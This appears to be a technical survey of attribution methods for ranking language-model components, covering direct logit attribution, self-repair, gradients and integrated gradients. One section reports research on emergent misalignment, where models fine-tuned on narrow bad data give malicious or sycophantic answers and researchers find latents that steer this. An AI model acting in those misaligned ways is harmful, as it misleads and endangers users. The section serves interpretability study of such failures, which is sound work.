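Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that part of a score's apparent success can come simply from reflecting which latents are active. Scores computed separately for each sentence seemed far better than scores averaged over the dataset. With the linear probe, the per-sentence scores had a correlation of 0.414 with the size of ablation effects, compared with −0.269 for the averaged scores. But many latents with high average scores are inactive in any given sentence, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. Among active latents only, the correlations were 0.202 and 0.285 respectively, so the per-sentence scores no longer had an advantage.

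There is no known right answer about which latents matter in ordinary reviews, so Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences. In one set, they appended a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a sentence without sentiment words, and in the other, they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then measured how well each score picked out the latents whose activation had changed, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed latent ranks above an unchanged one. Chance is 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for inserted sentiment and 0.520 for deleted sentiment.

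The deletions did affect GPT-2, whose preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many latents, each by too little to detect. Insertions may also be easier to trace because they all add nearly the same clause at the end of the sentence, where the researchers read the activations, whereas a deleted word can come from anywhere. In either case, an analyst should expect these scores to be less help in explaining why a model *failed* to react to something.

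### Activation differences

A natural way to look for the cause of a change in a model's behaviour is to compare its activity before and after the change. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ranked the 2.1 million latents of an autoencoder for GPT-4o by how much their activation rose after such training, then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that made it most misaligned.

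The "toxic persona" latent had the strongest effect but stood tenth by activation increase. The other nine of the ten strongest latents stood at 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. The average position of all ten was 229, compared with about 500 if the ranking had carried no information within the top 1,000. The ranking was useful, but steering only the first ten latents would have found one of the ten strongest, and steering the first hundred would have found four. Nobody steered the latents below the top 1,000, so stronger ones may exist there.

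Sometimes the latent at the top of such a list does have the largest effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the same experiment with the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most. The latent that fell furthest is most active on text that explains or instructs. Steering with it also did the most to restore good behaviour, bringing the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models. The other nine of the ten latents with the strongest steering effects ranked between 66 and 950 by drop in activation, and seven of them were outside the top 100.

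Even there, a latent's importance depended on how the researchers altered the model. Many of the latents that repaired a misaligned model did little to misalign the original model when suppressed. OpenAI describes these latents as protective, unlike the persona latents, which worked in both directions.

Activation can also rise for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports a partial replication in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers chose ten latents per model that looked relevant from the 200 that had shifted most towards the misaligned model, partly by reading their labels and partly by steering. In Llama, the chosen latents also became more active after training on *good* medical advice, though the increase was smaller. Part of the increase in the misaligned model therefore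 came from something its training shares with training on good advice. Ablating the ten latents made misaligned answers markedly less frequent in both models but didn't eliminate them.

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared activation differences with a score designed to estimate causal effects in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They explain that steering each of roughly two million latents is impractical, so an initial score determines which ones are tested. If that score selects for activity, the most influential latents may never be tested.

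Their alternative works on a single model that sometimes misbehaves. They collected pairs of completions to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable, and used gradients to estimate how much each latent raised the probability of each completion. A latent's score was the difference between the two estimates, averaged over pairs. A latent scores high only if it is active and the output is sensitive to it.

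They tried this on two problems. The first, with 35 pairs of completions, was a model that had become broadly misaligned after being trained to give inaccurate health information. The second, with 148 pairs, was a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In each case they took the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference and, for comparison, the 100 with the largest difference in activation between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. They steered with every latent in both sets, away from the bad behaviour in the misaligned model and towards it in the well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the results.

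In both cases, more latents from the attribution set than from the activation set could shift the behaviour, in either direction, and their average shift was larger. This didn't surprise Dupre la Tour and Mossing, because only attribution estimates a causal effect. They expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, which changes many behaviours at once.

The activation set came from comparing two models, and the attribution set came from comparing two kinds of completion by one model. The second comparison isolated the behaviour more closely, so the result doesn't show that the formula alone made the difference. But image classifiers give some independent support for ranking by attribution. Melander and colleagues selected channels in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, either by estimated contribution to the output or by activation. When they selected by contribution,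 they needed to remove fewer channels to stop the network from recognising a given class.

The same latent had the highest attribution difference in both of OpenAI's cases. Of all the latents tested, it also steered the model most strongly towards each problem, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that activated it most as long-form political argument and emotionally charged commentary. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with it, the model's answers became "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", and they named it the "provocative" latent. Someone who labelled it only from the texts that activate it might have called it a politics latent and passed over it.

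That latent had the highest attribution score, but only steering could show that it affected the model's behaviour. Many of the 100 latents with the highest scores shifted the behaviour when steered, and others did not. The labels would not have reliably separated the two groups, because words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan" make a latent look responsible for misalignment whether or not it has any effect.

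## Ranking by direct contribution to the output

Direct logit attribution measures how much a component's output pushes the logits towards the right answer and away from the wrong one. This captures part of how strongly the output responds to the component, which activity-based scores leave out. A latent that is very active but writes in an irrelevant direction therefore gets a score of zero. A single run of the model gives every component's score.

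The score measures only the direct path from the component to the output, though. It doesn't account for later layers, which may erase what the component wrote, compensate when it is missing, or use it to compute something else.

### The frozen divisor

A component's direct logit attribution is its share of the logit difference, (o · d) / σ, where o is what the component writes at the last position, d is the direction for the right answer minus the direction for the wrong one, and σ comes from the model's final rescaling. The 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, a member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, rescales with RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream h by the root mean square of its D entries,

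σ(h) = √(sum of the squared entries of h / D)

and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which d can absorb. (GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. That step is linear, so it doesn't affect the argument.)

The divisor σ(h) depends on the whole residual stream, so changing one component changes every component's share. Direct logit attribution ignores this by freezing σ at its value in the undisturbed run. Replacing o with o′ then has a direct effect of (o′ − o) · d / σ. If o′ is zero, this is the score with its sign reversed. The result is usually similar if o′ comes from an unrelated prompt, because there is no particular reason for o′ to favour the right answer, so o′ · d is usually close to zero. Direct logit attribution therefore ranks components by the effect that altering each one would have if later components and σ stayed fixed.

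### A toy network

Suppose a network's logit difference has three sources. Head A adds 4. A later head, E, reads A's output and removes three quarters of it, contributing −3. Everything else adds 2, so the total is 3.

Direct logit attribution gives A a score of 4. If we set A's output to zero, E has nothing to remove and adds 0 instead of −3, which leaves a logit difference of 2. Ablating A therefore lowers the logit difference by 1, not 4.

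Suppose the network also has a backup head, B, that contributes 1 when A is inactive and nothing otherwise. A still scores 4, because B changes nothing in the undisturbed run. But ablating either head alone now leaves the output unchanged, while ablating both lowers it by 1.

| | A | E | B | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 4 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A ablated, network without B | 0 | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
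| A ablated, network with B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A and B ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| E ablated | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

A score of 4 is thus compatible with an ablation effect of 4, 1 or 0, depending on what comes after A. With E, the score overstates what A contributes in the ordinary run, since only 1 of the 4 survives. With B, A does supply that 1 in the ordinary run, but the ablation effect doesn't reflect it. McGrath and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the component responsible for an output in such cases is the one that acts in the intact network or the ones that take over after an ablation.

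The score can also be too low. Suppose that 0.1 of the "everything else" comes from an early head, C, whose output determines where A attends, and that A adds nothing without C. In the network without B, ablating C removes its own 0.1 and the surviving 1 from A. The total reduction of 1.1 is eleven times C's score and larger than the reduction from ablating A. The heads in GPT-2 small that detect the repeated name are an extreme example of heads like C, with a direct effect of zero.

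### Erasure

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a head like A in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model. All the model's components share a residual stream with 512 dimensions. Researchers had speculated that some components free up space in it by removing vectors that later layers no longer need. An early head would write a vector, the next layers would read it, and a later head would write its negative.

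A vector intended for the next layer still has some projection onto the directions for "bottom", "Church" and every other token. Direct logit attribution counts that projection as a contribution to the answer, even if a later layer erases the vector before it reaches the output.

To follow a head's output through the network, Janiak and colleagues measured how much of it was still present in the residual stream at each stage:

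projection ratio = (h · o) / (o · o)

The ratio is 1 if h contains the whole of o and 0 if it contains none. Across 300 samples of training data, the ratio for the output of head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2) stayed at about 1 through layer 1, then fell close to 0 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2 and together removed a median of 90.7% of its output.

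Heads could write in opposite directions without one responding to the other. To test whether the six heads were responding to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from what the six heads copy and changed nothing else. The share of head 0.2's output that remained after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the six heads copying that output.

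They then compared direct logit attributions for the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 text samples. Head 0.2's score correlated at −0.702 with the score of the part of the six heads' output that depends on head 0.2. On average, the six heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's score, compared with 75% in the toy network.

Finally, they wrote four prompts for which direct logit attribution is misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and head 0.2 has a substantial score in favour of "bottom". That score barely changed when they fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, which suggests that it didn't depend on the sentence about the cupboard. The same test greatly changed the scores of the other heads that ranked highest on these prompts.

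Head 0.2 therefore pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text. Janiak and colleagues conclude that it doesn't directly contribute to the prediction, which goes somewhat further than their test allows, because about 39% of this constant push survives on average. The test changed the head's input and tracked its score, which shows that the head isn't using the prompt but not how much the model's preference for "bottom" would fall without the head. They also chose the four tokens because the tokens' directions line up with the head's output, and they studied one head in one small model.

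A constant push towards "bottom" looks like evidence on a prompt where "bottom" is right, but it tends to cancel out over many prompts with different right answers. Activation patching is also worth adding because it measures indirect effects as well as direct ones.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers in the Chinchilla model, a layer's direct contribution to the output was larger than the effect of ablating the layer. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's most likely answer. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts. One would expect ablation to have at least as large an effect as the direct contribution, because it removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

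To find out why, they ablated one attention layer and recomputed every layer's direct contribution. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Several later MLPs that had been pushing the answer's logit down now did so less. Attention layer 20 reacted like B in the toy network, and the MLPs reacted like E.

Adding up such reactions over all the prompts, they found that the later layers restored about 70% of the logit lost by ablating a middle layer. The size of the removed contribution best predicted the later layers' response at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that depth came from MLPs erasing less, so the 70% doesn't measure how much backup the model has. In the toy network, E alone restores 3 of the 4 that A loses, or 75%, without any backup head.

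Ablating early layers had large total effects, although these layers contributed almost nothing directly to the output. The effects of very late layers were almost entirely direct, since few layers come after them. Ranking a whole network by direct logit attribution therefore tends to favour late components over early ones that matter more. Comparing components within a single late layer is safer.

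Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small learned to compensate for missing heads because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, but it still compensates, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, however, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. They define

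self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, and replacing its output with one from an unrelated text lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative value for a head with a positive contribution means that later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, and the toy network's head C would show it.

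They ran this on Pythia-1B, an open language model, with a million tokens of text, and on models of several other sizes and families. Because a head tends to matter for only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the logit a little.

Self-repair varied widely around these averages, even from token to token for a single head in Pythia-410M. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, and the model did better with the head ablated. One head, 20.14, made significant direct contributions that had no clear relation to the effect of ablating it. An analyst therefore can't correct a ranking by discounting every late head's score by 70%, or by any other fixed amount.

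### Compensation by the normalisation

Rushing and Nanda expected attention heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of the self-repair. But heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed it too, and nothing comes after them except the final normalisation. (In the Pythia models, a layer's attention and MLP work side by side, so the last MLP can't react to the last heads.)

The explanation lies in the frozen divisor. Let S be the divisor in the undisturbed run and S′ the divisor after an ablation. If nothing else reacts, the new logit is S/S′ times the sum of the old logit and the direct effect, which gives

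change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

A head that supports the right answer usually writes in much the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Removing its output then makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution becomes larger.

When a head is ablated, a small change in the divisor can offset much of the head's contribution. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and ablating the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, which is less than half the size of the head's contribution. The offset is smaller for a logit difference, because the normalisation amplifies both logits. If the difference is 3 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, the change is 0.02 × 3 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.45, so only a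 tenth of the contribution is offset.

The choice of ablation also matters. Rushing and Nanda examined a last-layer head of Pythia-160M on the tokens to which it contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Setting another last-layer head's output to zero could raise the correct token's logit, although the head had contributed positively to it.

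Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. Part of the rest comes from a few MLP neurons that erase what earlier components wrote, and which neurons are active varies from prompt to prompt. It remains unclear why a model would compensate for damage that it never encounters in use. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the idea that each layer improves the prediction it receives, so later layers would correct an error whatever its cause.

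### Heads that push against the answer

Some components have large negative scores for a good reason. The best-studied example is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which makes the wrong name more likely on the indirect-object task. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing call its behaviour copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. They report that this explains 76.9% of the head's behaviour across ordinary text. Head 11.10 does the same to a lesser extent.

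On the sentence "All's fair in love and war", the earlier layers lean towards repeating "love". Head 10.7 counteracts this. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the head, the model predicted "love and love".

Sorting heads from the highest direct contribution to the lowest puts 10.7 near the bottom of the list for the indirect-object task, so an analyst who takes the top ten will miss it. Sorting by absolute size puts it near the top, but neither the size nor the sign of its score shows whether the head helps the model. On the indirect-object task, 10.7 suppresses the right answer, "Mary", because that name also occurs earlier in the sentence, so removing the head would seem to improve the model. On the sentence about love and war, removing it causes a mistake.

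Copy suppression also produces some of the self-repair in GPT-2 small. Head 10.7 subtracts more when the earlier layers predict the repeated word more strongly. After Wang and colleagues removed the three Name Mover Heads, that prediction was weaker, so 10.7 subtracted less. It acted like E in the toy network, and its smaller subtraction helped to hide the loss of the three heads.

### Attribution and patching in two reward models

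In April 2026, Nadaf reported one of the starkest disagreements between direct contribution and measured effect, in reward models. A reward model grades an answer by projecting its final vector onto a single direction, so each layer's contribution to the grade is one number, calculated the same way as for a logit difference.

Nadaf studied two 32-layer reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The pairs were grouped by qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. Direct attribution gave the highest scores to components near the end of the network. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten highest-scoring components in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of these three qualities.

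Patching pointed elsewhere. Nadaf took the run on the better answer, replaced one component's output with its output on the worse answer, and measured the change in the grade. For a helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, the two methods gave these top threes:

| Rank | By direct attribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last MLP (5.60) | First MLP (30.31) |
| 2 | Second-to-last MLP (1.90) | Second MLP (11.53) |
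| 3 | Third-to-last MLP (0.91) | First attention layer (6.09) |

The late MLPs had almost no effect under patching. The average rank correlations given earlier, −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM, compare the sizes of the two measures over all 64 components.

In Skywork-Reward, attribution took about 10 seconds per pair, while patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes. For the roughly 695 pairs in the study, that comes to about two hours for attribution and two weeks for patching.

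Nadaf explains the disagreement by redundancy, arguing that other paths compensate for a late MLP, while nothing downstream can recover what an early layer supplies. This can't be right for the last MLP, because no layer comes after it and only the final normalisation could compensate. Replacing the last MLP's output at the last token should therefore change the grade by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers.

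The near-zero effect may instead come from how the software copies activations. The two answers usually differ in length, and the software copies position by position only up to the length of the shorter one. If the better answer is longer, its last token keeps its original activation. In that case, patching the last MLP can't change the grade, which depends on that token alone. Or the last MLP may contribute about equally to both answers.

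The two measures also cover different parts of the text. Attribution counts only what a component writes at the last token, whereas the patches replaced its output at every shared position. Patching the first MLP alters the model's representation of nearly every word in the answer, so a large change in the grade is expected. But a change of 30.31 is suspiciously large, and the patched run may have resembled neither answer. Swapping one answer entirely for the other would change the grade only by the gap between them, which averaged 6.4 on helpfulness pairs.

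The correlations also rest on very few examples. Nadaf patched one pair for each of three qualities in each model, and the six correlations ranged from −0.445 to +0.125. Three are statistically significant, all negative, but the tests treat the 64 components as the sample, so they don't measure how the correlations would vary with other pairs. For ArmoRM, the attribution only approximates the grade, because it used a plain average of the directions for 19 objectives that the model weights differently for each prompt.

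The study shows that the two methods can produce almost entirely different lists, and that someone who used only direct attribution would have focused on the last MLPs. But its correlations are poor evidence about how well direct attribution predicts importance in reward models generally. A fairer comparison would be to patch only the last token, on many pairs, and compare each effect with the attribution for the same replacement.

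### When the two agree, and how to tell

Later layers don't always interfere. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They examined one such head, 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B, on 128 random passages. Wherever the head improved the model's prediction, they classified its behaviour, then calculated how much of the total improvement came from each kind.

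They did this separately for the direct, total and indirect effects of replacing the head's output:

| Share of the improvement due to succession | Direct effect | Total effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with output on random text | 33% | 30% | 5.8% |
| Replaced with average output | 38% | 27% | 6.5% |

With random replacements, the direct and total effects give nearly the same estimate of how much of the head's usefulness comes from succession. Gould and colleagues take the low indirect figures as some evidence that later layers add little to this behaviour. The agreement is weaker for acronyms, which the head also helps to complete. With random replacements, their share is 11% under the direct effect and 6.5% under the total effect.

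However, these are shares of an improvement, not sizes of an effect. If later layers compensated for exactly half of the head's contribution on every passage, the total effect would be half the direct effect, but the shares would be the same for both. The successor head is therefore better evidence that the two measures agree on what a head does than that they agree on how much it matters. Gould and colleagues also found that, on all 64 numbered lists they tested, ablating head 12.0 reduced the correct token's logit more than ablating any other head. But they measured only the direct effect, and the total effect is needed to tell whether the model could still count without the head.

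To find out whether direct attribution can stand in for importance in a given case, an analyst has to measure both using the same replacement, output measure and inputs. Rushing and Nanda used a helpful plot for this, with one point per token, the head's direct contribution on one axis and the change in the logit after ablating the head on the other. If later layers don't react to the ablation, the points lie on the line where the change equals the negative of the contribution. Points between that line and the line of zero change indicate compensation. The average alone isn't enough, because strong compensation on some tokens can cancel out breakage on others.

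If the effects disagree, the analyst can compute the direct contribution of every later component in both runs, as McGrath and colleagues did. For a component that supports the answer, the toy network and the formula for the normalisation suggest how to read the changes:

| What happens to later contributions after the ablation | Likely mechanism | What it means for the ablated component's score |
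|---|---|---|
| A negative contribution shrinks | Erasure or suppression | Part of the score never reached the output |
| A contribution near zero becomes positive | Backup | The score may be right about the normal run, and the ablation effect is too small |
| All contributions grow by the same factor | Normalisation | The score is right for the normal run, and the ablation effect is too small |
| A positive contribution shrinks | Later components build on the output | The score is too low |

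Several of these can happen at once. In the Chinchilla model, for example, later attention layers contributed more while MLPs erased less. Contributions can also change for reasons that have little to do with the ablated component's role, such as when the replacement comes from a text that contains something distracting. McGrath and colleagues found large differences between individual replacements and averaged over 15 of them for each prompt.

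An analyst who suspects erasure can confirm it with the method used on head 0.2, which removes the component's output only from the suspected eraser's input and leaves it in the residual stream everywhere else. If the eraser's negative contribution disappears, the eraser was responding to that component.

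## Ranking by gradients

Direct logit attribution misses whatever a component does through later layers, whereas gradient attribution includes it. For a component with present value x and baseline value x₀, the score is

score = (x − x₀) × slope

where the slope is the rate at which the output changes with the component, computed at x. (If the component is a vector, the analyst does this for each entry and adds up the results.) The score estimates how far the output would fall if somebody set the component to x₀, so a positive score means that the component seems to raise the output. The baseline can be any of the replacements used in ablation. If it is the component's value on another prompt, the method is attribution patching.

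*AtP* gives an example of how much compute this can save. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to score, counting each neuron once per position. Altering them one by one would take 2.7 billion runs, whereas attribution patching still needs only three passes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also used gradients to save compute when choosing which latents to steer.

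The method's weakness is that a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while ablation and patching usually make a large one.

### False high and false low scores

Suppose the later layers turn a component's value x into the output f(x) = x(x − 3), x is 3, and the baseline is 0. The slope is 2x − 3, which is 3 at x = 3, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9. But the output is 0 at both x = 3 and x = 0, so setting the component to its baseline doesn't change the output. As x goes from 3 to 0, the output falls to −2.25 and then rises back to 0, and the slope at 3 reflects only the start of the fall.

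The opposite error occurs where a curve is flat. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends. At x = 6, its slope is only 0.0025, so with a baseline of 0 the score is 6 × 0.0025, or about 0.015. Setting x to 0 would lower the output from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop more than 30 times as large as the score.

This second error is likely with attention heads. A head uses the softmax function to convert its match with each token into an attention weight, and softmax behaves like a sigmoid when only one match varies. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in a match hardly affects the weights, but a large change could redirect the head's attention completely.

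False low scores are harder to correct than false high ones. An analyst who tests the top-ranked components needs only one extra run to discover that a component with a score of 9 has no effect, but may never test one with a score of 0.015.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the slope at the present value with the average slope on the way there from the baseline:

score = (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ f′(x₀ + t(x − x₀)) dt

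For x(x − 3), the slope rises steadily from −3 to 3 and averages 0, so the score is 0. For the sigmoid, the average slope between 0 and 6 is 0.083, and 6 × 0.083 is about 0.5. Both scores are now correct. The score is always correct when only one component changes, because the slopes along a path add up to the total change in the output.

In practice, analysts average the slope at a few points. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that uses evenly spaced points ending at the present value. With five points, this yields 1.8 instead of 0 for the first example and 0.35 instead of 0.5 for the second. Placing the five points in the middle of their intervals would give almost exactly the right answer in both cases, so the placement of the points can matter as much as their number.

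Integrated gradients don't help with choosing the baseline. For x(x − 3) at x = 3, the score is 0 with a baseline of 0, 2.25 with a baseline of 1.5 and −4 with a baseline of −1. All three scores are correct, because each measures the effect of replacing 3 with a different value.

They also do not show how components interact. For example, suppose two components, a and b, both equal 1 and have a baseline of 0. Either one is enough to produce the output in a network that computes a + b − ab, but both are needed in a network that computes ab.

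| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both present | 1 | 1 |
| Slope × change, for each | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, for each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in output from removing one | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in output from removing both | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients move both components from 0 to 1 together and split the total evenly, so the scores are the same in the two networks. Yet removing one component has no effect in the first network and eliminates the output in the second. In this example, the plain gradient score perfectly predicts the effect of removing one component, because the output depends linearly on each component while the other stays fixed, but it does not predict the effect of removing both.

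An analyst could instead follow a separate path for each component, holding the others at their current values. This would give the correct effect of removing that component, but it takes several passes, whereas a single ablation measures the same effect exactly. Measuring all the interactions among n components would require testing every subset of them, which Arora and colleagues point out takes 2ⁿ runs. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ runs.

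A component inside the network adds a further complication. The version in *Matryoshka Attribution* moves the model's input in equal steps from one prompt to the other, averages the component's slope over those steps, and multiplies the average by the component's total change. But the component's value may not change in equal steps. If its value is 3u² as the input u goes from 0 to 1, the exact version of this calculation gives the first example a score of −3, although the true change is still 0.

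### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result about what we can learn from such scores in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They studied scores for input features, such as an applicant's income in a model that predicts loan repayment. We can extend the argument to components by treating one layer's components as the inputs to the layers after it.

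The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Slope times change isn't complete, since it gave a score of 9 when the output changed by 0.

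Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether the scores can distinguish two ways in which the output might respond to a feature within some range around its present value. For example, the output might rise with the feature or fall with it. They make two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously over an interval wider than that range, and some of the baseline lies in the interval but outside the range.
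- The possible models include every one that behaves in the specified way within the range and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. Reasonably large networks with ReLU activations, which are themselves piecewise linear, can meet this condition.

Any rule for choosing between the two behaviours from the scores alone then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability, across all models with the first behaviour, that the rule identifies the behaviour correctly. Sensitivity is the same measure for models with the second behaviour. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and no rule can achieve a better combination of the two than guessing.

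The proof changes the model at inputs the question isn't about. Two models might both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 5 at the present value x = 3. Near 3, one model's output rises by 1 for each unit of x, while the other's falls by 1. Between 0 and 3, each model's output can change in whatever way gets it from 0 to 5, so both receive a score of 5. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether raising x slightly would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model exists for any combination of local behaviour and score.

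This is a worst-case result, and attribution scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that. For a simple family of polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

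The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, and anyone who can run the model repeatedly can try the change they're interested in.

The theorem also doesn't settle what happens when a component takes its baseline value, which is what people ranking components most often want to know. It assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest, but this change goes all the way to the baseline. Integrated gradients give the exact effect of this change for a single component. With several components, interactions can still make the result wrong, as they did in the table. In practice, the theorem implies that a score computed for one replacement is poor evidence about a different change, such as steering the component upwards.

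### What gradient scores miss in language models

*AtP*, a 2024 DeepMind paper, was the first systematic comparison of attribution patching with measured effects. It tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two common ways in which important components receive scores that are much too low.

One problem is the saturated softmax, which affects queries and keys, the vectors that an attention head compares to determine where it attends. The remedy is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes. In a Pythia-12B test comparing a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China, this correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

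The other is cancellation between direct and indirect effects, which erasure and self-repair create. Suppose that a component has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5, so that its total effect is 0.5. If the slope overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

To disrupt the cancellation, the researchers repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradients that pass through that layer's contribution, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores. This greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that attribution patching had badly underrated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must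 have been between indirect paths.

The two corrections together make up the method AtP\*. Cancellation tends to vary between prompt pairs, so the repeated backward passes are less useful when averaging over many prompts. In that case, the researchers recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

Even the corrected method can miss important components, so the researchers suggest ablating random subsets of those it didn't select. If one of these components had a large effect, ablating subsets that contain it should give different results from ablating subsets that don't. The size of the observed difference puts a statistical upper limit on the effect the ranking has missed.

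These results support using attribution patching to decide which components to test. The researchers measured the compute needed to find the components with the largest effects, including the compute spent testing each candidate directly. They didn't examine how closely the scores matched the sizes of the effects, or how many components scored too high, because direct testing would reveal those errors. If someone publishes the ranking without testing it, those errors will go undetected.

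### How large the errors are

The size of the error is the subject of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For a change δ in a single value, they split the true effect into

effect = δ × slope + ½ × δ² × curvature + remainder

where the curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Adding the second corrects the score for x(x − 3) from 9 to exactly 0. For the sigmoid, it only raises the estimate from 0.015 to 0.059, because the curve at 6 gives little hint of the steep part near 0. Zhang and Wang's solution for large changes is to split them into several steps and correct each one. Three steps bring the sigmoid's estimate to 0.45.

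They found that most of the error comes from the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times as large as the curvature of the component alone, which comes, for example, from the shape of a neuron's activation function. The two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting for the component's curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction. This needn't contradict the success of the softmax correction, which deals with queries and keys and replaces the softmax estimate with an exact calculation.

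Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign for individual scores, the ratio of the curvature term's size to the score's size. A ratio well below 1 suggests the score is reliable, while a ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the score. The ratio is 1 for x(x − 3) and about 3 for the sigmoid, so it flags both. It could miss an error that comes mostly from the remainder.

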